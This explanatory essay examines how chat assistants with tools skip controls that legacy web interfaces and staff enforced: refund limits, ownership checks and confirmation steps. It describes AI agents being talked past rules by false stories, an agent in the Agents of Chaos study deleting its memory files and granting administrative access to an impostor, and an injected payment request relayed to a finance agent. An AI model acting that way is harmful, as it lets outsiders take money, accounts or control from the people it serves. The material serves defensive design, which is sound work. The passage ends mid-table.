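# When a chat assistant bypasses controls that the old interface enforced

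## The legacy path and the chat path

A shop's website may refuse to refund the same order twice, while the shop's new chat assistant pays a second refund to any customer who asks. The website's check is still in place, but when the company added the assistant, it built a second route to the refund system without that check.

Many companies are adding chat assistants, which run on large language models (the kind of software behind ChatGPT), to systems that people used to reach through forms, menus and support staff. The **legacy path** is the older route, including the screens, the rules on the company's servers and the employees. The **chat path** reaches the same function through a conversation with the assistant. A **control**, or guardrail, is anything that stops, limits, delays or records an action, such as a password prompt or a supervisor's required approval.

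The chat path is usually much shorter, which is most of its appeal. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, an adviser who needed to issue a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes and now types a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Some screens in systems like that only collect information, and removing them does no harm. Others enforce a control, but the two kinds look much the same to the adviser.

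### A refund on the legacy path

A hypothetical online lamp shop lets customers ask for a refund within 30 days of purchase. It pays refunds of up to $200 automatically and sends anything larger to a supervisor. It accepts one refund request per order.

A customer bought a $60 desk lamp twelve days ago, and it flickers. She first logs in with her password, which establishes who she is (**authentication**), and the shop's server opens a session that ties her later clicks to her account. From then on she is the **principal**, the person or program on whose behalf the system acts. The system has to establish who the principal is and can't rely on her claim alone.

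When the customer opens the order page, the server looks up the orders under her account and sends back only those, so she never sees a stranger's order or a button to refund it. Deciding what a known person may do is called **authorization**. People often confuse it with authentication, which establishes who the person is. A bank customer can prove her identity and still have no right to see her neighbour's statement.

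The order page shows a refund button beside the lamp. The shop enforces its one-request rule only by hiding that button once a request exists for the order. The developers never wrote the rule anywhere else because customers had no other obvious way to send a request. This was already a bit sloppy, since someone with technical skill can send a request to the server without using the page, but few customers do, and the shop got away with it.

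She clicks, fills in the form, and her browser sends the order number and the amount to the server. The server checks that the order belongs to the principal, that it is no more than 30 days old, and that the amount is $200 or less. A place like this, where software checks a rule and can refuse the action, is an **enforcement point**. Her request for the lamp passes all three checks, so the server records the refund in the database and $60 goes back to her card.

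If she had bought a $450 chandelier, the last check would have put her request in the staff queue, where a supervisor would have looked at the order and decided. His written instructions may be one line long, but he also notices things that nobody wrote down, such as a customer's fourth broken chandelier this year. After attackers took over more than twenty thousand Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, the programmers' site Stack Overflow published the essay *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*. It argues that a large share of real-world authorization never existed as software and was left to the discretion of whoever handled the request. The essay does not try to measure that share, but its claim is plainly right for at least the shop's chandeliers.

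### The same refund on the chat path

Now suppose the customer opens the chat window instead and types that her lamp flickers and she wants her money back. The shop's software puts a **system prompt** before her message and sends both to the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the customer normally does not see. This one describes the assistant's job and repeats the refund rules in ordinary English.

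The model processes the instructions and the message as one run of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). This creates a weakness called **prompt injection**, in which a model treats text it reads as instructions, against its operator's wishes. The text can come from the customer or from an email or document that the assistant opens. Database engineers dealt with a similar weakness by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely. The shop's rules are now sentences in a text that the customer with the lamp can add to, even though she is not attempting prompt injection.

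Suppose the model concludes that the refund is in order. It still cannot pay it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets out the mechanics for developers in Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The developer gives the model a list of tools and specifies the inputs that each one takes. To use a tool, the model produces a **tool call**, a structured request that ordinary software can process. Here it would contain the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. The company's own code then runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, and the model carries on from there, possibly with another call. For the lamp there would probably be two rounds, one to look up the order and one to refund it. (Anthropic runs a few tools itself, such as web search, but a tool that pays refunds would be the shop's own.)

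This arrangement makes controls possible because some of the company's own code always runs between the model's request and the money, and that code can refuse the request. A company can also add an **action guard** there, which is software outside the model that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. But the model can't see the code behind a tool. Anthropic notes that Claude receives only the tool's description and its results. A refund tool that checks the date of purchase and one that pays every request can therefore look identical to the model until a call fails.

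The service that receives the tool call has to identify itself to the refund system. Developers can give it a **delegated credential**, which lets the assistant act with only the current customer's rights, or a **service account**, a credential that belongs to the software itself and often carries wider rights than any single customer has. The service account is less work because one key works for every customer, but it can give the assistant access it does not need. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The agencies also point out that when an intruder acts through a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate; the shop's log would attribute every refund to "assistant".

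The principal can easily be lost at this step. Stack Overflow observes that a direct request from one program to another at least carries the caller's identity. A sentence in a chat window does not, so the system has to attach the identity again before the tool call runs. If the customer logged in before opening the chat, the service can take her account number from the session, where nothing she types can change it. If it takes the number from the conversation instead, it treats her as whoever she claims to be. This is one way to create a **confused deputy**, a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

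### Where the two paths join

Both paths end in the same database because the shop keeps one record of refunds. It matters how far upstream of the database they meet, and the developers decide this when they choose what the refund tool connects to.

In the more careful version, the tool sends its request to the same place on the server as the web form does, under the customer's identity. The server therefore still applies the ownership, 30-day and $200 rules, however the model interprets them, and a refund for the chandelier still goes to the staff queue. But the chat path skips the order page and the form, where the one-request rule was enforced. A customer who got $60 back on Monday can open a new chat on Tuesday and ask again. If the model fails to look for an earlier refund, or finds one and pays anyway, she gets another $60.

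In the other version, the developers take a shortcut. Perhaps the old server code is hard to separate from the web page and they have a deadline, so they connect the tool directly to the function that pays out money. The two paths then join only at the database. The chat path also skips the server rule and the staff queue, and the limits exist only as sentences in the system prompt.

| Rule | Control on the legacy path | Chat path joins at the server rule | Chat path joins at the database |
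|---|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to the customer | Order page and server rule | Server rule | No control |
| 30 days | Server rule | Server rule | System prompt only |
| Supervisor above $200 | Server rule and staff queue | Server rule and staff queue | System prompt only |
| One request per order | Refund button | System prompt only | System prompt only |

The first row is the worst because even the system prompt leaves out ownership. Ownership was never one of the shop's refund rules, since nobody needed to state it on the website.

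In an intermediate case, the tool might call the right server code but do so under a service account. The ownership check then compares the order with the assistant's account instead of the customer's and refuses every request until a developer exempts the assistant from the check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also describe a timing problem, in which a hypothetical support agent gets broad access at start-up and then relies on stored authorization decisions. An attacker who takes over a connected scheduling component can use account functions that should have required a fresh check on every request, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

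A developer who tests whether the assistant can do what the website does is testing for **capability parity**. The assistant would pass this test in both of the shop's versions, since it can look up orders and pay refunds. Neither version has **control parity**, a stricter standard that requires everything the assistant does to meet controls at least as strong as those on the legacy path.

The shop could get closer in two ways. The assistant can **inherit** a control by acting, under the user's identity, through the enforcement point that the legacy path already uses. Or the developers can **restate** the control by writing the rule again in the prompt or in a separate policy check. Commercial products make inheriting possible. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) announced that assistants in Amazon's call-centre software could look up orders, process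 refunds and update customer records with no human involved. (MCP is an open standard for offering tools to models.) The same release lets a company turn an existing module of its call-centre workflow into a tool, so that scripted and AI-driven service share the same business logic. This helps only if the control is in the module, so a rule built into a button on a web page, like the lamp shop's, will not carry over.

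### Assistants that talk and assistants that act

An assistant with no tools can still cause trouble. Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a lamp. She may rely on this, but no record has changed, and the server rejects the form when she submits it on day 45. If the assistant has a refund tool that joins the legacy path only at the database, the tool skips the server's check, so the assistant can make the same mistake and refund her on day 45.

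The law may hold the shop responsible either way. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a British regulator, tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that keeps giving people wrong information about their cancellation rights and an agent that overlooks the extended returns policy when it decides on refunds. In both cases, the CMA advises refining the prompts and workflows quickly. That is reasonable, but while the shop can often correct a false statement before the customer acts on it, a better prompt does not recover money that the agent has already paid.

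*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), a test of how banking assistants handle fraudulent callers, divides an assistant's tools into read tools, which return information, and write tools, which change the database, for example by transferring money or resetting a PIN. Pai and Xian warn that a single unsafe tool call can lose money even when the assistant's reply sounds cautious. The transcript of a chat is therefore poor evidence of what the assistant did. The assistant might politely promise to consult a supervisor after a tool call has already paid the refund. Read tools don't change the database, but they can give a caller someone else's home address.

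Companies have moved considerably from AI that only talks to AI that acts, though probably less than the published figures suggest. Salesforce, which sells agentic AI (systems that take actions), surveyed 3,075 customer service professionals in spring 2026 for its *State of Service* report. Of these, 66% said their organization used agentic AI, up from 39% a year earlier. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tracked publicly available MCP tools and found that tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. But Stein measured use by downloads, and 90% of those were for software development, so the finding is weak evidence about shops.

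Customers seem willing to let AI act for them. The research firm Gartner (2026) reported that 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them. *Agentic AI and consumers* (CMA, 2026) gives a more cautious and more believable account of the market than Salesforce does. It found that, as of March 2026, businesses were already using agents to process refunds, but mostly within tight limits, and that the agents commonly handed cases over to people. Since then, on November 30, Amazon's cloud division added three more capabilities to its customer service agents, according to *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026).

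## What the old interface enforced, and where each control lived

The lamp shop kept its refund controls in the server code, a web page, the staff queue and a supervisor's head. Most companies have a similar mixture. A control's location largely determines whether it still works once a model calls the **backend**, the programs and database behind the screens.

Legacy controls fall into roughly eight kinds, based on where they were located. The last column below applies when developers have connected the assistant's tool directly to the function that changes the record.

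| Where the control lives | Example | When a model calls the backend directly |
|---|---|---|
| Server rule | The server refuses refunds after 30 days | Works only if the tool call passes through it |
| Check in the browser | The order form rejects a quantity of minus one | Gone |
| Button or field that does not exist | The booking page has no field for changing the price | Gone if the tool accepts that input |
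| Fixed order of steps | The page for changing an email address comes after the page that asks for a code | Gone unless the server tracks the steps |
| Friction | A customer waits 20 minutes on the phone | Gone or much weaker |
| View-only display | An employee can read a file on screen but has no download button | Gone, since the model receives the contents as text |
| Staff judgement | A supervisor notices a fourth broken chandelier | Gone unless the request still reaches him |
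| Log entry | The record names the employee who approved a refund | Often still there, but with the assistant's name |

### Rules on the server

A server rule is a check in the company's own code, on a machine that the customer cannot alter. The theory behind it dates back at least to 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by the MIT computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. They regarded one, **complete mediation**, as the main foundation of any protection system: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

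They concluded from it that the system needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and that designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because a person's authority may have changed since. The support agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's example breaks the second requirement because it relied on authorization decisions stored at start-up.

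A company achieves complete mediation only if it puts the check where every request must pass through it. Older systems often don't do this, and no one notices. The lamp shop's 30-day rule is on the server, but it might be in the code that handles the web form, while the underlying function pays whatever amount it receives. That made no difference while the form was the only thing that called the function, but an assistant's refund tool that calls it directly would skip the check.

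The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of recurring software flaws maintained by the non-profit MITRE, has listed this mistake since 2006. *CWE-288* covers products that require authentication on one route but not on another. MITRE often sees it in web applications whose developers assume that people can reach a program only through a "front" screen, when they can reach it directly. The remedy is to send all access through a single choke point and check permissions there every time. The entry is about authentication, but developers can make the same assumption about a refund limit or an approval.

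Besides keeping intruders out, server rules can keep records correct. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy and neglected the commercial need for integrity. Their paper led to a workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarizes their proposed policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

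A **well-formed transaction** changes data only through a program that keeps the records consistent. At the lamp shop, a refund program might return the money, mark the order as refunded and adjust the day's takings. It completes either all three changes or none. Employees can run the program but can't edit the figures by hand. If developers give the assistant a general tool for writing to the database, the model can make one of those changes and omit the others. Even a refund the customer deserves could then leave the accounts wrong.

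**Separation of duty** divides a job so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one employee adds a new supplier and another approves the first payment. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended something similar, comparing it to a bank deposit box that needs two keys. A service account can let one person do both parts of the job. If an employee asks an assistant to add a supplier and then to approve the payment, the server receives two requests from the assistant, and nothing in them shows that one person made both. Requiring two different accounts doesn't help much if the company runs two assistants and the same employee can use both.

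### Checks in the browser and buttons that do not exist

A browser check is code that runs on the customer's machine and inspects what she has typed before the browser sends it. MITRE's *CWE-602* describes the flaw in which a server relies on the client (the customer's browser or app) to protect it. In one of its examples, the client logs a user in and only then sends a command to change that user's address. The server doesn't check that the login happened, so an attacker who removes the login step from his copy of the client can change someone else's address.

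MITRE advises developers to repeat on the server every security check that the client performs, but many don't. GCVE's *CWE-602*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 285 vulnerabilities of this type. The most recent, from October 2026, was in RUGGEDCOM CROSSBOW, an industrial product that did not properly check on the server whether a user was allowed to schedule special operations.

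An assistant can cause the same failure without attacking anything, because its tool calls never pass through the browser's code and so the check doesn't run. Skipping a browser check used to take some technical skill and a motive, but on the chat path every customer request skips it. The company may also lose a warning sign. MITRE notes that a server receiving input the client should have rejected may indicate an attack. Once an assistant starts sending such input by mistake, it becomes much weaker evidence of one.

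An interface can prevent a request by having no button or field for it. The lamp shop's one-request rule depended on this, and so do most prices. A booking page displays the price of a trip but has no field for changing it. A chat window accepts any request, and researchers got a travel assistant built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to change a trip's price. With a chat assistant, the limit depends on which inputs its tools accept. If a tool for updating bookings accepts a price, the model can send one. Developers can keep the old limit if they think to leave price out of the tool's inputs.

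### Order and friction

Some controls consist of a fixed order of steps, such as entering a code from a text message before changing an email address. MITRE's *CWE-841* covers products that require several steps but do not ensure that users complete them all in order. Its example is a file server that should receive a username, a password and a file request, in that order. If the server accepts a password and a file request without a username, it might still send the file.

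Many websites enforce the order of steps only through the order of their pages. Tools have no pages, so a model can start by calling the tool that changes the email address. The model will probably choose a sensible order most of the time, so the missing control is easy to overlook in a demonstration. The order holds reliably only if the server records which steps the customer has finished and refuses each step until the earlier ones are done.

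Scanning software may not find the problem, because it has no information about a particular shop's rules, such as wanting the code before the email address. MITRE says that automated analysis of source code can detect some instances. It also says that researchers have under-studied how to classify business-logic flaws, even though attackers frequently exploit them.

**Friction**, such as a delay, a limit on the number of attempts or a confirmation screen, makes an action slower or more laborious without forbidding it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated its value with a four-letter password, which gets nearly all of its protection from the slowness of typing. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords. A person making one guess every five seconds would need more than 26 days to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second, the speed they considered, would need less than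 half a second.

Companies often put a control on one screen and forget the other routes. MITRE lists a product that locked people out after too many wrong passwords, but only in its graphical interface. Anyone could keep guessing through its API, the interface meant for other programs. GCVE's *CWE 288* dates that case to 2003. A chat assistant can also remove limits that nobody had counted as a security measure. For example, a phone queue holds each person to one call at a time, but the same person can open fifty chats.

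Confirmation screens are a more complicated case because they mainly protect honest people from their own mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished mistake prevention from protection, and thought that a mechanism that people can deliberately bypass has little value as protection. An "Are you sure?" box lets customers who clicked on the wrong order back out, though it won't stop a thief. A company that drops the box will probably see more of these mistakes.

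The shop can get most of the old control back with a confirmation button that ordinary software displays and only the customer can press. Having the model ask before it acts is the more obvious substitute, but Stack Overflow dismisses any confirmation that the model can satisfy by generating the right words. That is correct where an attacker is involved, since the same model that may have misread the request also judges whether the customer agreed. It is a little too strict for ordinary slips, because a customer who reads "I'll refund the chandelier" can still object that she meant the lamp.

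### View-only displays and log entries

A view-only display lets people read a file but gives them no way to download or edit it. This was never a strong control, because anyone can photograph a screen. Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" for the general problem of controlling what people do with information after they receive it. They found that few computer systems attempted this and that the existing mechanisms were incomplete. A model that opens a view-only file receives the contents as text, bypassing the display, and can repeat or summarize them in a reply that carries none of the file's restrictions.

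A log entry lets someone discover an action later and perhaps reverse it, and it discourages employees who know that their names are on it, but it can't block the action by itself. Clark and Wilson considered the audit trail as important as their other two requirements. Saltzer and Schroeder were less enthusiastic, comparing such records to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but the owner will see the damage. They noted that in a computer, a clever attacker can undo the damage, including the records of it.

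Changes made through a chat assistant are usually still logged in some form, because the database records them. But the old interface often collected the useful details. A staff refund screen may require the employee to choose a reason, while the assistant's refund tool may have no input for one. Stack Overflow recommends that companies record the principal, the session and the prompt behind every action an agent takes. Somebody also has to review the logs. In the Instagram takeovers, the assistant repeatedly performed the same privileged action for unrelated accounts over about six weeks, a pattern that would have been fairly easy to spot.

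### Judgement that nobody wrote down

Saltzer and Schroeder used the term **prescript** for a rule that gives a person the chance to think before granting access. The lamp shop's $200 limit is a prescript, and a tool that pays refunds directly removes the supervisor's chance to think.

A Stack Overflow essay argues more generally that companies gave support staff broad powers in software because they trusted them to refuse odd requests, so the systems behind the staff did few checks of their own. When a company puts an agent in the same position, it keeps the broad powers but loses the refusals, and no other part of the system detects the change. On this view, the agent mainly reveals that the company's security already depended partly on a person. A more capable model would not fix this, because the attacker would still be the one talking to it. The essay recommends identifying what the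 person used to check and putting those checks into code that the conversation can't influence.

The writer has a stake in this conclusion, having created an open-source governance layer for high-impact agent actions, according to the biography published with Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote*, the same essay under another headline. This stake is a reason to check the argument carefully, though people who build such tools are also likely to have seen the problem firsthand.

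The essay's main example only partly supports its argument. The essay reports that Meta confirmed a separate component should have verified that the email address belonged to the Instagram account, and that this check never ran. So Meta did intend to have a software check. The essay maintains that a support worker would have sensed something wrong when a stranger redirected a celebrity's recovery email. That may be right, but most of the stolen accounts would have given a support worker much less reason for suspicion.

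### The help desk at Clorox

Hackers made requests like these to a human help desk at Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household products. Clorox had paid the technology company Cognizant for over a decade to run the desk, which employees called about lost passwords. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that Clorox sued Cognizant on July 22, 2025, and puts its losses at $380 million.

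According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox's written procedure required help-desk workers to direct callers to MyID, a tool employees used to verify their identity and reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the worker had to ask for the caller's MyID username and manager's name before resetting anything. After a reset, the worker had to email the employee and the manager, so that employees would learn of resets they hadn't requested.

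The complaint alleges that none of this happened on August 11, 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes a series of calls in which the caller first asked for a new password for an employee's account with Okta, a login service. The worker told him to connect to the company's private network first, and he replied that he had no password for that either. The worker reset both. The caller then said that his multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that many systems require after a password, wasn't working, and the worker reset that too. In later calls the same day, he got more resets and had the phone number for text-message codes changed.

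He used the account to gather information about Clorox, then repeated the trick for an IT security employee whose account had privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but it still had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing. Nobody had sent the notification emails for the first employee's resets.

These are Clorox's allegations, although it has recordings of the calls. Cognizant answers that Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk work, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, from the law firm Hunton, explains that the court regarded password and multi-factor resets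 as critical security functions rather than low-level administrative tasks. The court was ruling on whether the case could go forward, so its decision doesn't establish what Cognizant did. But a company that thinks of resets as routine administrative work is more likely to hand them to an assistant without much thought.

If Clorox's account is right, the case casts doubt on the idea that human discretion kept these systems secure. A caller who has lost his password, can't reach the network and then has trouble with his second factor should worry a service desk worker, but this worker showed no sign of concern and, according to the complaint, did not even ask the scripted questions. Clorox's service desk manager had been holding weekly meetings with Cognizant's managers about the rules, and Cognizant had repeatedly assured Clorox that its staff were following them.

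The case supports the other half of the argument. Clorox had written the rule down, but nothing enforced it, so the worker was evidently able to reset a password without verifying anyone. A rule like this is much like a sentence in a system prompt, because both work only if the reader follows them.

The human desk may still have limited the damage by slowing the attackers down. The complaint describes how attackers took over two employees' accounts through several phone calls, while the attackers on Instagram took more than twenty thousand accounts. The comparison is rough, because the attackers wanted different things and two accounts were enough to cripple Clorox. But each phone call occupies a worker for several minutes, even when the worker exercises no judgement, and the next worker might be more careful. An assistant can hold thousands of conversations at once, all with the same gap.

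We also can't tell from a lawsuit how often staff refuse, because companies don't sue over calls that went well. I therefore can't assume that Cognizant's desk was typical.

 

Stack Overflow's essay therefore seems to be right about where many controls were but to overstate how well they worked. A company could replace a desk like the one in the complaint with an assistant that has the same controls and still give out passwords to strangers.

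### Is a missing button a control?

Suppose the lamp shop's website has no way to change the delivery address after payment, because the developers meant to build that feature but never did. Customers who move house have to phone. The new assistant has a tool for updating orders, which can also change the address. A thief who gets into a customer's account can now redirect a chandelier that the customer has already paid for. It is debatable whether the developers have removed a control or only added a missing feature.

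One argument against calling the missing change-of-address button a control is that nobody chose to leave it out. No one tested whether its absence prevented address changes, or would have noticed if it had stopped doing so. The server might always have accepted a change of address from anyone who knew how to send one, and Saltzer and Schroeder held that protection should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers. Treating missing buttons as controls is also impractical. Every website lacks countless buttons, so if each absence counts as a control, no assistant that does anything new can have control parity. Under that standard, customers who have moved house would spend more time on the phone.

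Still, the missing button did stop thieves, whether or not the developers intended it to. Other people may also have come to rely on it. The shop's fraud team might check the address only at payment, because until now it couldn't change afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves accepted that ignorance, like contracts and barbed wire, can provide some protection from outside the computer.

They also described a feature that was left out on purpose. An airline might let its reservation agents book and cancel seats but not print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management. To the agent at the desk, this looks exactly like a feature the developers forgot. A team that adds an assistant years later often won't be able to tell the difference, especially if the people who designed the screens have left.

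The best reason for caution is their principle of **fail-safe defaults**, under which a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to permit it. If developers grant too little access, someone soon complains and they fix it. Granting too much can go unnoticed in normal use, since few customers report that they can do more than they should. Giving the assistant an address field just because the database has one violates this principle.

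The shop should not have relied on a missing button to prevent an action, but someone should still decide whether the assistant may take that action. A comparison of the website and the assistant therefore has to include actions the old screens never offered. A reasonable test is whether the shop would have added the button if a customer had asked. It would have refused a button for second refunds, so that absence was a control. It would probably have agreed to one for changing the address, but with conditions such as a fresh login and a cut-off before dispatch. The developers will have to write those conditions because the old website has no such checks for the assistant to reuse.

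## How a control is lost: a missing check, borrowed authority or a persuaded model

An assistant can skip one of the old controls for three reasons, which news reports tend not to distinguish. All three could apply to the lamp shop.

A **missing check** is a condition that the developers never wrote, in code or in the system prompt. For example, if the assistant can change a delivery address after payment and no conditions apply, a thief who has got into a customer's account can ask it to send the customer's chandelier to his own house.

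Now suppose the refund tool calls the server under a service account, and a developer has exempted that account from the ownership check. If a customer gives her neighbour's order number, the server issues the refund because the request comes from the assistant, though it would have refused the same request from her. In this failure, called **borrowed authority**, the tool runs with the assistant's rights instead of the customer's.

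The 30-day limit might exist only as a sentence in the system prompt. A customer on day 45 asks for a refund and the model declines. She then explains that an employee promised her an extension, which is untrue, and the model pays. This is a **persuaded model**. (A model can also break a written rule with no persuasion at all, for instance by failing to look for an earlier refund. The weakness is the same.)

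### A test for each

The most useful test is to make the same tool call without the model, using a plain script with the same inputs and credential. If the software refuses the call, an enforcement point covers that rule, and it doesn't much matter what anyone says to the assistant about it. If the call succeeds, either the model was the only safeguard or there was none. Two more tests can then identify the failure.

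| Failure | Script with the assistant's credential | Script with the customer's own rights | Plain request in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check | Succeeds | Succeeds | Usually succeeds |
| Borrowed authority | Succeeds | Refused | Usually succeeds |
| Persuaded model | Succeeds | Could go either way | Usually refused, until someone supplies a good story |

The last column needs many fresh conversations, because the same model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. The failures can also overlap, for example when a shop relies on a sentence in the prompt to restrain a tool that has far too many rights.

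In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, the independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic (2026) ran something close to the script test on LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. The researcher wrote in advance a tool call that a compromised model might produce, redirecting a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain executed the call against a mock payment system. The call was well formed, and LangChain's default settings did not check whether that account was allowed.

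Mellafe Zuvic also read the public code of LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit and found the same arrangement. All three let a developer choose which tools the assistant has. None, by default, decides whether each call is allowed with the values the model has filled in. This doesn't make the frameworks defective, and Mellafe Zuvic does not report it as a security bug, since their makers leave that decision to the developer. But a developer who has carefully picked five tools out of fifty may easily believe that the job is done. (Mellafe Zuvic built a product that performs the missing check, and it refused the same call.)

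Reports on the Instagram takeovers mix up these failures. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) calls the incident a confused deputy but also says the bot had not been taught to verify the account's owner. The security expert Bruce Schneier concluded in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this work. Meta's explanation, that a separate verification step never ran, points to a missing check. If that is right, a script would presumably have succeeded too.

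The confused-deputy label fits, because the assistant could change accounts that the attackers could not. Schneier's diagnosis seems less useful because the public accounts don't suggest that the attackers needed to manipulate the chatbot, though he is right that nobody can block every way of manipulating one. A company that accepted his diagnosis might withdraw the assistant but leave the unchecked function in place, where another program could call it.

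### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. In it, he tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a special right to write to any file in that directory, which also contained the company's billing records.

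One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The compiler had rights from two sources. The customer lent it her rights when she ran it, and it was supposed to use those for the debugging output. It also had its own right to the directory, for the statistics. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name and could not specify which rights to use, so the operating system accepted the request if either set allowed it.

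Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

He also observes that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong later, when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra right for an unrelated purpose. The lamp shop's refund function goes wrong in the same way once the assistant calls it directly, and a review of its code would find no change.

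Tymshare added a way for a program to choose which of its two authorities to use, so that a request made with the customer's rights would properly fail. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer **capabilities**, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and she can pass only capabilities she has. An order number typed into a chat is like the name of the billing file. It identifies the order but doesn't show that the customer has any right to it.

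Borrowed authority is an ordinary option in current products. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the person who makes an agent can connect it to another service with their own credentials. Everyone who uses the agent then reaches that service with the maker's rights. Microsoft warns that users might see information or take actions that only the maker's account permits, yet the option is on by default. Administrators can turn it off, but some probably leave it on because agents that run on a schedule would otherwise fail, with no user present to sign in.

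A language model makes Hardy's problem harder in several ways. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, point out that a model's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance, that authority may pass through several agents before it reaches a tool, and that the hostile request can arrive inside a document. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary, and the payment tool receives a valid credential. The payment service can verify which program is calling, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

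### Why a sentence carries no identity

Two people can type "Please refund order 1041" even if only one of them owns the order. The website can tell them apart by their login sessions, but their messages are identical.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They describe an action's context as including who has logged in, what task that person set and who may use which resources. Two runs of an agent can contain the same text and end in the same action, yet only one may be a violation because their contexts differ. So no filter can tell them apart by examining only the text and the action.

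Siu and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy closely fits borrowed authority. A logged-in user lacks permission to reach a resource, but the agent has permission and reaches it for her. For example, an employee who may not open the personnel database can ask an agent for everyone's salary without needing to trick it. Siu and colleagues distinguish this from direct prompt injection, in which a customer tells an agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's secret pricing method. That case belongs with the persuaded model because the customer is trying to override a written rule.

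Once the system has attached an identity to the request, where it sends that identity also matters. Stack Overflow's sketch of a repaired account-recovery function takes the principal from the login session as a separate input and stops if that principal does not own the account. A weaker design gives the identity to the model and relies on the model to check whether it matches the account's owner.

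*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing live agents that had email accounts, their own computers and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent compared Discord's user IDs, which stay the same when a display name changes, and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the agent accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and reassigned administrative access.

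The agent made the right comparison in one conversation but not in the next. As a partial remedy, Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. This would probably have helped, but the model would still have had to check the ID each time. Ordinary code that compared the two IDs before every privileged action would have refused both times. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their study can't show how often agents make this mistake.

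### Measuring the gap

Set notation gives a way to count the actions that an assistant should not be able to take. Let **U** be the actions that the user has a right to request, **R** the actions that the legacy rules allow in the present state of the records, and **A** the actions that the assistant's tool can complete with its credential, after any checks in the software behind it. The legitimate actions are those in both U and R, written U ∩ R. The gap is everything else that the tool can do:

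**gap = A − (U ∩ R)**

Suppose the lamp shop has only five orders. The customer with the flickering desk lamp placed four of them, and a stranger placed the fifth. Each possible action is a full refund of one order. The last three columns show whether each refund is in A under three ways of connecting the tool.

| Order | In U? | In R? | Server rule, customer's identity | Server rule, exempt service account | Payment function directly, service account |
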